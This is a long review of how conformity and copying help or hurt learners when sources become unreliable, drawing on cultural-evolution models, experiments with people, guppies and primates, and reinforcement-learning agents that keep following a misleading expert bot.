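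Even a slight bias toward the more common of two behaviours eventually lets it take over the whole population. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* models a learner who raises each behaviour's share to a power f before comparing them, so that f = 1 gives proportional copying, and the takeover happens with f at only 1.1. According to *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, when there are many variants and learners look at three people, conformity preserves the variant that was most common at the start, even if it wasn't in the majority, and eliminates the rest.

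The equation has no term for how well a behaviour works. If the environment changes and the behaviour with a 40% share becomes the better one, conformity still reduces its share. It can recover only if something else favours it, such as people discovering its advantage for themselves.

Suppose that a newly useful behaviour starts from nothing, and that in each generation 5% of those who copied the old behaviour then discover the new one. Under proportional copying, more than half the population has the new behaviour after 14 generations, and eventually everyone does. Under conformist copying with D = 0.5, its share stops rising at about 15%, because conformity removes it as fast as people discover it. The new behaviour takes over only if the discovery rate is above about 6% at D = 0.5, or about 11% when conformity is at full strength.

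### Change over time and differences between places

The anthropologist John Tooby raised this problem as an objection to early models of conformity. In those models, selection favoured conformity when different behaviours worked best in different places. Tooby argued that a conformist bias strong enough to preserve these local differences would also block useful new behaviours after the environment changed.

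Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, tested the objection with a model in which the environment varied across time and space. Each group lived in one of two environments, each with its own best behaviour, and a group's environment could switch from one generation to the next. Some people migrated between groups. Individuals inherited a tendency to copy and a strength of conformity. They learned for themselves when the evidence was clear enough and copied otherwise. At the start, 99.99% of individuals relied entirely on individual learning. Henrich and Boyd ran 152 simulations of 300,000 generations each.

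Strong conformity evolved under a wide range of conditions. In one set of runs, the strength of conformity (D) stayed close to its maximum as long as the environment switched in no more than one generation in five. It stayed above 0.8 until the rate reached about two in five, and fell almost to zero at higher rates. Reliance on copying was much more sensitive to environmental change, falling from 67% of learning when the environment switched once in fifty generations to 20% when it switched three times in ten.

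The falling share of copying suggests that Tooby's objection did not hold in this model because so many people were learning for themselves. When change was frequent, most people followed their own evidence, which was usually right, so the new behaviour could become the majority almost at once. Even in the more stable environment, about a third of learning was individual, far above the 11% in the example above. The result describes what selection favours over many generations, and a conformist can do well on average but still do badly just after each change.

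Migration also led conformity to evolve to a higher level, because each group always contained some newcomers with habits from elsewhere, and conformity helped learners avoid copying them. Without migration, most people already behaved correctly, so copying the majority was not much better than copying anyone.

*Adaptive Social Learning Strategies in Temporally and Spatially Varying Environments* (Nakahashi, Wakano and Henrich, 2012) modelled spatial and temporal variation separately. In the spatial model, people moved between sites with different best behaviours. In the temporal models, the best behaviour changed for everyone at regular intervals and never changed back, so anyone who copied immediately after a change was wrong. Spatial variation strongly favoured conformity, but temporal variation did not. The spatial effect was stronger when more people migrated and when individual learning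 carried a larger fitness penalty. Having more than two possible behaviours also favoured conformity, probably because mistakes are then spread over several wrong options, so the right one is more likely to be the most common.

Following the majority helps a newcomer to an unfamiliar place, but it hurts just after the environment changes. Suppose a newcomer arrives where 80% of people have the locally right behaviour. Copying one person at random gives the right behaviour 80% of the time, and following the majority of three random people gives it about 90% of the time. If a change has just made the behaviour of a 20% minority the right one, copying at random succeeds 20% of the time and following the majority of three only about 10%. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports the same pattern in people, who conform mainly after moving to a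 new group.

Conformity helps a learner who has moved somewhere new only if the same behaviour is best for the learner and for those the learner observes, as Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity*. Otherwise, the learner's best behaviour is probably rare, and following the majority leads the learner away from it. In the simulations of *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning*, conformity worked well for members of a large group, but it was no better than copying at random for members of a small group with different needs.

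Other theorists doubt that conformity is a generally good rule, even in the long run. Eriksson, Enquist and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical points in current theory of conformist social learning*, argue that the models favouring it rely on unrealistic assumptions, including that everyone knows every available behaviour. In reality, an invention starts with one person, so most learners haven't seen it at first. In their own models, copying at random spread useful behaviours faster than conformity did, and outcompeted it unless culture changed very slowly. They also found that the ability to judge a behaviour's quality mattered more than any rule based on how common it was.

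Part of the disagreement may come from treating conformity as all or nothing. Kandler and Laland (2013), in *Tradeoffs between the strength of conformity and number of conformists*, found that a population can support a few strong conformists or many weak ones. But in all the models, a learner has the same basic difficulty after a sudden change, because the majority is out of date until enough people have learned something new.

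### Copying through a long calm

Two environments that change equally often on average can affect how people learn very differently. In what modellers call white noise, changes of every size come at any time. In red noise, slow variation dominates, and long calm periods separate a few large changes. Climate tends to behave like red noise. An earlier simulation of 15 learning strategies, *Learning, climate and the evolution of cultural capacity*, found that large variation favoured individual learning in white noise and social learning in red noise.

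*The evolution of conformist social learning can cause population collapse* (Whitehead and Richerson, 2009) describes how a calm period can leave a population unable to adapt. While the environment is stable, the old behaviour keeps working. Individual learners put more effort into getting information than conformists do, so they leave fewer offspring and may disappear. Nobody is then keeping track of the environment, but this has no visible effect while conditions hold. When a large change comes, everyone copies a behaviour that no longer works, and hardly anyone can find a better one. Fitness falls, and the population may shrink sharply or die out.

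The mixture of copiers and individual learners in Rogers's model is stable only if the environment changes often enough to keep rewarding individual learners. In the earlier example, 44% of the population learned individually and had a payoff of 0.8, while a copier with up-to-date information had a payoff of 1. If each strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff, a little over thirty generations without a change reduce the individual learners to fewer than one in a thousand. When changes occur at random in one generation out of ten, a given run of that length has only about a 3% chance of passing without one, but such runs are far more common in red noise.

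Whitehead and Richerson found that copying was less likely to take over completely when individual learning was cheaper, when the population was larger, or when people learned from their parents or without a conformist bias. Once copying had taken over, the population was likely to die out unless people copied successful individuals. This exception makes sense because, after a change, anyone who happens to be doing better stands out, even though the majority may all be wrong.

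How well the model explains real history is uncertain. In Jones (2009), *Conformists may kill civilizations*, the two modellers suggest that it fits the collapse of the Maya and of the Norse settlements in Greenland. The Norse kept to Scandinavian ways as the climate worsened and did not adopt the more effective methods of the Inuit. Luke Rendell, an organizer of the copying tournament, told Jones that the idea was plausible but that researchers lacked the data on how people learn to test such models.

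### Information cascades

The collapse model requires many generations of selection, but a group can go wrong much faster, even if everyone in it reasons perfectly. Two 1992 papers showed how: Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

Suppose one of two options, A or B, is better for everyone, and at first each is equally likely to be the better one. People choose one after another. Each person has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. They can also see earlier choices, but not the signals behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own signal.

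The first person follows their signal, which reveals it to everyone else. If the second person's signal agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out, and the second person follows their own. So if the first two people both choose A, the third knows that both signals favoured A. Even if the third person's signal favours B, the evidence is two to one, and A is still 70% likely to be better. The third person therefore chooses A whatever their signal, and the choice reveals nothing about it. The fourth person and everyone after them are in the same position, so they all choose A too, which is called an information cascade.

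The first two people both receive correct signals 49% of the time and both receive wrong ones 9% of the time. In the remaining 42% of cases their choices cancel out, and the next two people start again. The chance that the group eventually locks into the wrong option is therefore

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.155,

or about 15%. Fewer than 2% of groups are still undecided after ten people. If people with evenly balanced evidence toss a coin instead, the chance of a wrong cascade rises to about 25%.

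Each person in the cascade still does better by following it than by using only their own signal, which would be wrong 30% of the time. But the group wastes information, because a hundred people who agree in a cascade provide no more evidence than the two signals that started it. If 101 people each used only their own signal, the majority would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times. Nakahashi and colleagues trace the logic of conformity to this result, known as the Condorcet jury theorem, which depends on people judging independently.

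Cascades also hide changes in the environment. If B becomes the better option after everyone has begun choosing A, most new private signals will favour B. But people who do not suspect a change will continue to choose A, so others will not learn of the signals that could correct them. A cascade is still easy to break, because so little evidence supports it. Someone whose signal is right 90% of the time has stronger evidence than everyone before them combined, and should choose B if the signal points that way, even after a thousand people have chosen A.

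### When a fixed rule should break

Under these models, a learner who enters an unfamiliar setting should benefit from copying those who know it, provided that the same behaviour suits them all. The same rule should fail in a familiar setting if the right behaviour has changed and the sources have not caught up. The novelty of a task is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI system's deference will fail, which depends on whether the source is still reliable on that task.

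Copying rules should also recover at different speeds. Learners who copy according to current payoffs can detect a change as soon as the old behaviour stops working, unless luck hides it. Rules based on past success, age or prestige take longer to recover because these reflect what worked over years. The majority becomes a good guide again only after most people have switched, which strong conformity can prevent. Recovery then depends on how many learners still find things out for themselves.

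Experience before the change should matter as much as the change itself. Regular encounters with unreliable sources give a population or an AI system some reason to keep learning individually. After a long run of reliable sources, it has had little reason to do so, and a rare, large failure should therefore hurt it more than the same amount of unreliability spread over time.

Agreement among sources should be most misleading when the sources have seen one another's answers. In that case, adding sources who can also see the earlier answers should help very little, while even one new, independent piece of good evidence could change the outcome.

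## Do people and animals stop copying when it no longer helps?

People and animals often stop copying when it no longer helps, but mainly when they can see that something else works better. In experiments, people copy less as they improve at a task, and they switch crops when a neighbour's crop earns more. Many would do better if they copied more. But guppies can keep swimming a needlessly long route to food after the fish that introduced it have gone, and both children and adults copy steps that obviously achieve nothing.

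### How people decide whether to copy

Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2011), in *The evolutionary basis of human social learning*, tested nine predictions from cultural evolution on 255 people, nearly all of them students at the University of St Andrews. In each trial, a participant chose between two answers. For example, some judged which of two virtual foraging sites held more apples, and others judged whether two drawings showed the same shape from different angles. Participants earned a bigger bonus if they performed better.

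In the first two of the four experiments, most participants answered alone, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, saw what up to 12 other people had chosen, and could then change their answer. In the other two, participants had to choose between examining the problem themselves, which reduced their bonus, and seeing other people's answers for free.

All nine predictions received some support. Participants were more likely to switch to a majority that disagreed with them when they felt unsure. This was sensible, because unsure participants were wrong more often. They also copied more when the problem was harder, when examining it cost more of their bonus, and when the other people agreed more with one another. Having more people to copy increased copying in three of the four experiments. When participants knew how well a possible source had done, they preferred high performers, especially if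 they were doing badly themselves.

The third experiment comes closest to showing people giving up copying. As participants practised over 60 trials, they earned more from examining the problems themselves and became less willing to rely on the answers of one or three people. They relied on groups of five as much as before. This pattern fits the threshold rule, since five people are usually more reliable than one.

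Participants rarely conformed in the strict sense of giving a majority more than its proportional influence. They did so only when they saw many other people's choices and felt unsure, and even then a bare majority was not enough. Morgan and colleagues suggest that this could explain why people in the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments copied less than theories of conformity predict. Those people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group give an obviously wrong answer, and perhaps the task was so easy that they trusted their own eyes.

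People also differ in how well they judge a source. In an experiment in *The Role of Intelligence in Social Learning*, participants with high scores for abstract reasoning could tell from a demonstrator's actions whether the demonstrator was doing well, and copied only when it seemed worthwhile. Those with low scores could not tell, and copied unconditionally if they knew that the demonstrator had a high score. They were relying on a label that would stay the same even if the demonstrator started doing badly.

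### What people do when the best choice changes

None of the experiments by Morgan and colleagues had a source that was reliable at first and then became unreliable. McElreath, Bell and colleagues (2008), in *Beyond existence and aiming outside the laboratory*, came closer by changing the task partway through. They asked 163 students, in groups of four to seven, to run virtual farms and plant either wheat or potatoes each season. One crop yielded 13 units on average and the other 10, but yields varied, and the students didn't know at the start which crop was better. The students worked four farms in turn, for 15 seasons each, and the better crop on each farm was set by chance.

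From the second season on each farm, students could look up what their neighbours had just planted and how much it had yielded. The software recorded what each student looked at. McElreath and colleagues compared five models of learning by how well they predicted the students' 7,900 choices.

One model fitted far better than the rest. In this model, a student gives about two-thirds of the weight to their own experience and a third to their neighbours. From the neighbours' information, they favour the crop with the higher average yield, or the more popular crop if the yields are similar. With the fitted values, yields account for 92% of the neighbours' influence when the observed averages differ by one unit, but popularity accounts for 62% when they differ by half a unit. Popularity also has a disproportionate effect. When yields are tied, a crop that three out of four neighbours plant has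 about a 90% chance of being copied, which is higher than its 75% share.

This order helps just after a change, when the majority is often out of date. In evolutionary simulations that McElreath and colleagues ran alongside the experiment, strategies that compared payoffs first usually drove out pure conformity. The students' choices fit this well, since on each farm they improved most between the first and second seasons, as soon as they could see one another's results. Students improved much more slowly in earlier experiments that hid neighbours' yields, including those in McElreath, Lubell and colleagues (2005), *Applying evolutionary models to the laboratory study of social learning*.

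But the farm task made recovery easier than it often is in life. Moving to a new farm gave students a cue that conditions might have changed, and because nobody could see neighbours' choices in the first season, they never had to reject outdated advice. The yields they saw were also exact and clearly due to the crop, which is rarely true of success outside the laboratory.

### Copying too little

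Several experiments have found that people copy too little, even when copying is easy and profitable. In *Social learning solves the problem of narrow-peaked search landscapes*, Acerbi, Tennie and Mesoudi (2016) asked 80 students to design a virtual arrowhead over three seasons of 30 hunts each. The score depended mostly on the arrowhead's height, width, thickness and shape. Height, width and thickness each had two good values, one better than the other, so someone who improved the design a little at a time could get stuck on a fairly good arrowhead and never find the best one.

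Twenty students worked alone. Before each hunt, the other 60 could choose to copy one of five demonstrators, whose total scores were on the screen. One demonstrator in every set eventually found the best design, worth 1,000 points. The researchers varied how much a near miss earned. When near misses earned little, students had few clues to follow. Those working alone then finished about 119 points lower than when near misses earned a lot, while those who could copy finished only about 50 points lower.

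Copying was therefore most useful when learning alone was hardest, as theory predicts. But students copied only slightly more in the harder condition, and overall they would have done better by copying more. Mesoudi (2011), in *An experimental comparison of human social learning strategies*, had already reported that copying high scorers was beneficial but underused. *Selectivity in social and asocial learning* reports that about three-quarters of the adults in his task chose to learn alone, even though they were paid for success, and contrasts them with young children, who use social learning much more.

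Why people hold back from copying is unclear. Morgan and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that laboratory tasks are often easy, mistakes have small consequences, and people enjoy trying for themselves. If so, people might copy more when the stakes are high. People may also doubt that a source's advice applies to them. In an experiment by Efferson and colleagues, the best choice for the demonstrators was sometimes not the best one for the learner. When learners had no information about whether they and the demonstrators had the same best choice, they ignored the demonstrators altogether, even though they had nothing else to guide them.

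Learning alone can also have benefits that a score doesn't measure. In *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort*, Derex and Boyd (2018) gave people unfamiliar problems that all followed a general rule. Seeing other people's solutions had mixed effects on whether participants worked out the rule, but those who saw solutions needed more evidence to work it out. Someone who copies a good answer without learning the rule will find it harder to produce a new answer when conditions change.

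### How a sensible group can get stuck

Even if each person copies for good reasons, the group as a whole may not recover from a mistake. *A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making* describes a model, similar to the one McElreath and colleagues fitted, that makes it possible to see why. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two options. Let a be the probability that a person's own experience leads them to the better option, and x the share of the group that chose it last time. The probability that the person now chooses it is

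(1 − σ)a + σx^θ / [x^θ + (1 − x)^θ].

Here σ is the weight people give to others' choices. The exponent θ is 1 for proportional copying and higher for conformity.

Relying heavily on others' choices can help or hurt a group, depending on where it starts. Take a large group in which each person's own experience points to the better option 70% of the time, with θ = 3, and suppose everybody starts on the worse option. If others' choices get 30% of the weight, most people switch within two rounds, and the share choosing the better option settles at 78%. If others' choices get 70% of the weight, the share gets stuck at 23%. With that same weight, a group that starts evenly split reaches 91%, well above the 70% people would manage alone.

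The group gets stuck when heavy copying is combined with strong conformity. With the same 70% weight but proportional copying, it recovers from a completely wrong start and settles at 70%. Morgan and colleagues found that participants copied more when problems were difficult, and conformed when they were unsure and could see many other people's choices. These results suggest that a large group facing a hard problem is at greatest risk of getting stuck on an early mistake, although it could also benefit most from a good start.

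### Guppies on the long route

The clearest experimental case of a copied habit outlasting its usefulness comes from guppies. In *Social transmission of maladaptive information in the guppy* (1998), researchers trained small groups of guppies to reach a feeder by either a short route or a longer one that took more energy. They then gradually replaced these founders with untrained fish. Three days after the last founder was removed, the route the founders had learned still strongly influenced which route the untrained fish took.

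The habit also slowed learning. Untrained fish that swam with founders trained on the long route took longer to learn the short route than fish that foraged alone.

Individually, the guppies may not have been making a mistake. A fish that leaves its shoal to explore is in greater danger from predators, so a longer swim in company may be the better choice in the wild. The whole group could save energy by taking the short route, but no single fish can safely try it first. Similar habits may well exist outside the laboratory, since many fish appear to learn from one another where to feed, rest and mate, and how to get there (Stanley et al., 2008).

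### Children who copy useless steps

Children can copy unnecessary actions even when they could easily see that the actions are unnecessary. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2004) compared 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda with 16 three- and four-year-olds in Scotland. Each watched an adult get a reward out of a box. The adult first removed a bolt on top and pushed a stick into the hole beneath, which achieved nothing because a barrier blocked the way to the reward. Then the adult opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull the reward out.

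One version of the box was opaque and hid the barrier. The other was clear, so anyone could see that the stick hit the barrier. The table gives the median share of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole.

| Participants | Order of boxes | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | Opaque, then clear | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees | Clear, then opaque | 0% | 8% |
| Children | Opaque, then clear | 71% | 80% |
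| Children | Clear, then opaque | 75% | 80% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step when the box was opaque, but mostly skipped it when the box was clear and they could see that the step did nothing. Those that saw the clear box first went on skipping the step with the opaque one, so they seem to have remembered how the box worked. The children copied the step with both boxes. The adult had told them to get the reward however they liked and then left the room, so they probably weren't copying just to please the adult.

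Psychologists call copying useless actions "overimitation." It can be persistent. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions a three-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times. Researchers disagree about its cause.

One explanation is that children misunderstand how the object works. When an adult deliberately does something to an unfamiliar box, a child may assume the action is necessary and copy it automatically. Experiments by Lyons, Young and Keil, among others, fit this account. According to *The role of parietal cortex in overimitation*, children copied steps such as stroking a box with a feather even after being told to get a toy out as fast as possible. If the children had known the feather did nothing, at least some of them would presumably have skipped it to save time.

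Another explanation is that children are learning the proper way to do something, much as they learn table manners. This would better explain why overimitation increases with age, since confusion about causes should fade as children learn how things work. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, found that overimitation increased between the ages of five and eight, even with familiar objects that left little room for such confusion. Adults copy useless steps even more faithfully than preschool children do, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*.

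Social pressure alone can't explain this copying either. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) put a puzzle box among the public exhibits at Edinburgh Zoo. As visitors approached, a researcher posing as another visitor opened the box, adding some useless steps. Most of the children and adults who then tried the box copied every useless step, although nobody had asked them to and they didn't know they were in an experiment. The older children in Marsh and colleagues' study copied more when they watched a live person instead of a video, which suggests a social motive. But they also copied more when that person avoided eye contact, which is hard to explain if they were copying to please.

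The two explanations are compatible, and each may be right for some ages and tasks. People may also have a general habit of assuming that deliberate actions have a point. Horner and Whiten mention an earlier experiment in which three-year-olds left out a useless action after the demonstrator followed it with "Oops". In their own experiment, children saw the full sequence three times before their first try, with no sign that any of it was a mistake. According to a more recent review, *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, studies differ so much in their tasks and scoring that it is hard to tell which findings hold generally.

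### Why some copied habits last

A wasteful habit can last because it still works. The critical social learner described by Enquist and colleagues looks for an alternative only when a copied behaviour fails. The long route always led the guppies to food, and the useless steps never stopped the box from opening. A learner needs to see a better option to give up such a habit, as students did when they could compare their neighbours' yields.

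Some wild primates seem to make such comparisons. *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning* describes two groups that tried several techniques for opening an unfamiliar food. In one group, the best technique worked 47% of the time, compared with 8% and 5% for two others, and it became the most common. The animals' choices depended most on how well a technique worked, then on the rank of the animals using it. *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions* also reports that copying the most rewarding techniques explained how new ones spread in a wild primate.

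Seeing a better option doesn't help much if trying it is difficult or dangerous. *Increased initial task difficulty drives social foragers to develop sub-optimal conformity* contrasts great tits, which mostly kept to the method they had seen for opening a puzzle box, with house sparrows, which tried a variety of options. The sparrows already knew how to open their feeding wells and only had to learn which ones held food, so exploring was easy. The tits would have struggled to work out the box alone, and they had little reason to explore because the box never ran out of food. *Social demonstration of colour preference improves the learning of associated demonstrated actions* found that animals easily learn by themselves which cues signal food, but learn new actions more easily from others. A copied skill may therefore be harder to replace than a copied preference.

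The guppies' long route persisted even after every original group member had been replaced. Each newcomer joined fish that already took that route, and later became an example for the next newcomer. In Brown and Laland (2002), *Social learning of a novel avoidance task in the guppy*, untrained fish overwhelmingly took the same escape route as trained companions while those companions were present. Once the trained fish had gone, the others used both routes equally often, but still escaped faster than fish that had never had trained companions. They had lost the arbitrary preference for one route while remaining better at escaping. The tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a habit may be easier to break when the animals that already have it leave together than when they leave one by one.

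People can keep a habit for social reasons even when everyone knows of a better method. The right word or greeting depends on what other people use, so nobody can work it out alone. Someone who follows an inefficient custom may still benefit from fitting in. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that many human copying rules come from ordinary learning through reward. If so, people should gradually stop following a source whose advice no longer helps, but they may continue if the group rewards them for following it.

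## What does an agent trained beside experts do when its guide is wrong?

In the best-studied case, the sphere-following agent from the first section kept following a misleading bot even though it could observe that it was losing points. Every guide in training had followed the right order, so the agent never had to learn when to stop following.

### How following emerges from an agent's own reward

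An agent can learn to follow another agent without being rewarded for following. In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Borsa, Munos and colleagues, 2017), a learning agent and a teacher shared a small grid of rooms. The goal was in one of eight corners, and the learner was rewarded only for reaching it. When the learner could see the whole grid, including the goal, the teacher's presence did not affect its final performance. When only the teacher could see the goal, the learner came to use the teacher's movements and reached the goal in fewer steps.

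In a harder version, the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to find the teacher, get close and follow it to the goal, and it could do this in a nine-room grid without further training. But when Borsa and colleagues removed the teacher, the agent stayed in its starting room and waited, unless it could already see a goal. It had crossed the other rooms many times behind the teacher without learning its way around. They fixed this by hiding the teacher more and more often during training, until the agent could reach the goal alone.

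Agents trained beside experts do not always learn to follow them. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) used a grid with three identical tiles that agents had to visit in a hidden order. Agents gained 1 point for a correct tile and lost 1.5 for a wrong one. Standard reinforcement learning agents trained beside experts learned nothing from them. Each visited one tile, which always earned a point, and then stopped.

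The learning rule explains why. A policy-gradient algorithm, the kind used here, changes the agent's parameters in the direction

Σ ∇log π(a | s) R,

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode, π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, and R is the reward that followed. If the agent earns nothing in an episode, every R is zero and so is the update, however instructive the expert's behaviour was. Ndousse and colleagues therefore gave the agents a second objective, which was to predict what they would see next. This requires anticipating the other agents' moves, so a network can learn about the experts even in episodes without reward. Most agents trained this way overtook the experts. They waited while an expert took the penalties for trying out different orders, and followed once it had found the right one.

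Two results fit the theory of when copying is useful. When wrong tiles carried no penalty, agents could explore alone safely, so they did not come to rely on experts. In the second result, one agent could at first solve the task alone, but after about 500,000 episodes it depended on the experts and stopped exploring when they were absent. When Ndousse and colleagues changed the mix at that point to 75% solo episodes, the agent kept the ability both to solve the task alone and to follow experts.

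### The sphere-following agent

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, by DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team, moved this task into a three-dimensional world with hills and obstacles. Each world has at least four coloured spheres, which the agent must visit in a hidden order, over and over. The first sphere always earns 1 point. After that, the correct next sphere earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The order works equally well in reverse, so with n spheres a random guess is right with probability

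2 / (n − 1)!,

which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five. During training, a bot that knows the order visits the spheres correctly.

The team trained the agent with five ingredients:

- Memory, in the form of a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next.
- An expert to follow.
- Expert dropout, which makes the expert disappear and reappear at random during an episode.
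- An attention loss, the side task of predicting the partner's relative position.
- Automatic domain randomisation, which widens the range of worlds as the agent improves.

To measure how much the agent learned from its partner, the team compared its score in three conditions: with the expert present throughout (A_full), for the first half only (A_half), and not at all (A_solo). With E as the expert's own score, the measure is

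CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E.

An agent that ignores the expert scores about 0. One that follows perfectly but is helpless alone scores about 0.75, because it loses half its points in trials where the expert leaves halfway. An agent that also remembers the route scores about 1.

The team then left out one ingredient at a time.

| Ingredient left out | Result |
|---|---|
| Expert | The agent avoids the spheres and scores about zero |
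| Memory | The agent scores about zero |
| Attention loss | The agent treats the bot as background and scores about zero |
| Expert dropout | The agent follows well but cannot continue alone |
| Gradual widening (all worlds mixed from the start) | CT is about half as high |
| Gradual widening (hardest worlds from the start) | The agent hardly learns |

The complete agent reached a CT of 0.85 in flat worlds with four spheres, even with recordings of a human player in place of the bot. The later journal version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), describes this ability as few-shot imitation, meaning that the agent picks up a new route from a brief demonstration while its parameters stay fixed.

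### Faithful copying of right and wrong routes

Every task has two equally good directions, so the team could check whether the agent was copying the bot or solving the task independently. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction the bot had shown.

The agent also coped when the team added random noise to the bot's movements, which had never happened in training. With up to 30% noise, it could still work out the route and remember it, and at 50% it could still succeed by following the bot. Beyond that, the bot itself no longer showed a usable route.

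The agent failed when its guide moved well but went the wrong way. In one episode, the bot showed a correct route for 900 steps, then switched to an incorrect one, and the agent kept following. In another, the bot showed an incorrect route for the first half of the episode and then disappeared, and the agent kept repeating that route alone. These are single illustrative episodes, but they show that expert dropout, which taught the agent to remember a good route, also lets it keep repeating a bad one after the guide is gone. The guppies similarly kept using the long route after its founders were gone.

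### The anti-expert test

To test the problem systematically, Shah and colleagues paired the trained agent with three kinds of bot: the usual expert, a bot that moved at random, and an "anti-expert" that always went to an incorrect sphere next. The worlds were 32 metres square, with obstacles and five spheres. Each pairing ran with 100 random seeds, and the bot now stayed for the whole episode.

The agent followed the anti-expert as competently as it followed the expert, steering around obstacles from one wrong sphere to the next and losing points. It scored far below a random policy. An agent that stood still or wandered would usually have finished with 0 or 1 point.

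The agent had feedback, because its network received the reward from the previous step as an input. Shah and colleagues would have wanted the agent to follow the anti-expert to the first two spheres, see the penalty at the second, and then start exploring for itself, as a critical social learner does.

Under the original scoring rules, such a learner could have identified the correct ring by the fourth sphere. Five spheres can form twelve different rings, ignoring direction, one of which is correct. Each ring joins five of the ten possible pairs of spheres. A penalty for moving between two spheres shows that they are not neighbours in the correct ring, which rules out half of the twelve. If the agent keeps following the anti-expert, the second penalty leaves two rings and the third leaves one. Its score would then be −2, from 1 point for the first sphere and three penalties, and it could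 go right for the rest of the episode. A guide that is always wrong is thus very informative to a learner that keeps track of its rewards, but for this agent it was worse than having no guide.

### Why training produced an uncritical follower

Whenever the bot was visible in training, it had access to the correct order. As the agent improved, the team varied seven features of the task, including the size of the world, the density of obstacles, the bot's speed and how often it disappeared. None of these affected whether the bot was right, so the agent had to learn what to do when the bot was absent but not when it was mistaken.

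An agent that closely follows a perfect guide loses points mainly through its own slips, such as straying into a sphere on the way to another. The penalties it did receive therefore probably taught it to follow the guide more closely, which is the wrong response when the guide is wrong. This is an inference from the set-up, since nobody has measured how the agent interprets a penalty. The team found units in the network's memory whose activity showed whether the expert was present, and a unit that was active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whatever reward it had received there. Other parts of the network may well track reward, so this is only a hint about how the agent treats penalties.

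The difficulty of the task also mattered. In an early experiment, the team trained an agent in small, flat worlds with four spheres that did not get harder during training. The agent first learned to follow the bot, then to remember the route, and finally to do without the bot by trying different orders and using the penalties to find the correct one. It then completed the cycle more efficiently than the bot, and its CT fell back towards zero while its score kept rising. The threshold rule predicts this for a learner that can do as well alone. The team never saw this experimentation in agents that had not first learned to follow.

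The team wanted an agent that was good at learning from others, so they prevented this last stage. They made the worlds harder as the agent improved, which meant that following an expert stayed more rewarding than exploring. This worked, but it also removed the agent's main reason to develop the skill it would need with a bad guide.

This makes the failure harder to classify, because goal misgeneralization requires an agent that could do the intended task after a little tuning. The final agent could not solve the task without a bot. The early experiment suggests that a similar agent can learn to explore once it knows how to follow, but it doesn't show that a little tuning would be enough in the harder worlds. Still, a missing skill cannot fully explain the failure, because an agent can avoid the spheres without knowing the order, and agents trained without an expert learned to do so.

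### Training agents to follow selectively

The team called the result unsurprising and proposed training with a greater variety of partners, including noisy ones and ones whose goals differ from the agent's. They hypothesised that the agent would then learn when to rely on a partner and when to explore. Shah and colleagues endorsed the idea but tested variety only on a different problem, the coin-collecting game from the first section. In the original training, the coin was always at the far right. When they placed it at random within the last 20% of the level, the agent learned to collect it wherever it was. It is encouraging that so little variety was enough, but Shah and colleagues also warned that designers will struggle to anticipate every kind of variety that matters.

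Some evidence suggests that agents can choose between partners. Ndousse and colleagues moved their agents to a maze and added two bots that moved at random alongside the experts. The agents still did better than agents trained alone or by direct imitation. However, a bot that moves at random is easier to dismiss than one that heads straight for the wrong place. In the training task, the agents could also see how well others were doing, because each agent turned from red to blue as it collected rewards and went back to red after a penalty. An anti-expert would have stayed mostly red. The sphere-following agent had no such cue, because its sensors did not pick up the score that human players saw above each avatar.

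Later work has studied selective learning in much simpler settings, such as bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average payoffs. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (2026) presents a method for finding and using partial expertise when there may be no expert among the other agents, and shows that the method converges to the best policy.

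Barfuss, Tittel and Mann (2026), in *Learning Together, Better, Faster*, show that agents can learn from reward alone when to copy. In each round of their model, the world is in one of two states, and two agents each receive a noisy signal of the state, which may be strong or weak. A coin toss decides which agent chooses first, and the other sees that choice before making its own. Each agent gains 1 point for choosing the action that matches the state and loses 1 otherwise. The learning rule makes an action more likely after a given observation if that action has brought more reward there, and it includes nothing specific to copying.

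When the two states were equally likely and the signals noisy enough, the agents learned to copy when uncertain. An agent choosing second trusted a strong signal but gave up a weak one if the leader had chosen differently. At the noise level where learning together helped most, a leader following its own signal is right about 64% of the time, while a weak signal is right about 56% of the time and a strong one about 72%. So the second agent does better by copying the leader only when its own signal is weak. This raises its accuracy to about 68%, and the pair's average reward is 14% higher than that of an agent learning alone.

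The advantage of learning together depended on leaders using their own evidence. When one state was more likely than the other, leaders with noisy signals began to ignore those that pointed to the rarer state, and the advantage shrank. Once leaders ignored these signals completely, their choices no longer carried any information, as in an information cascade, and the advantage disappeared.

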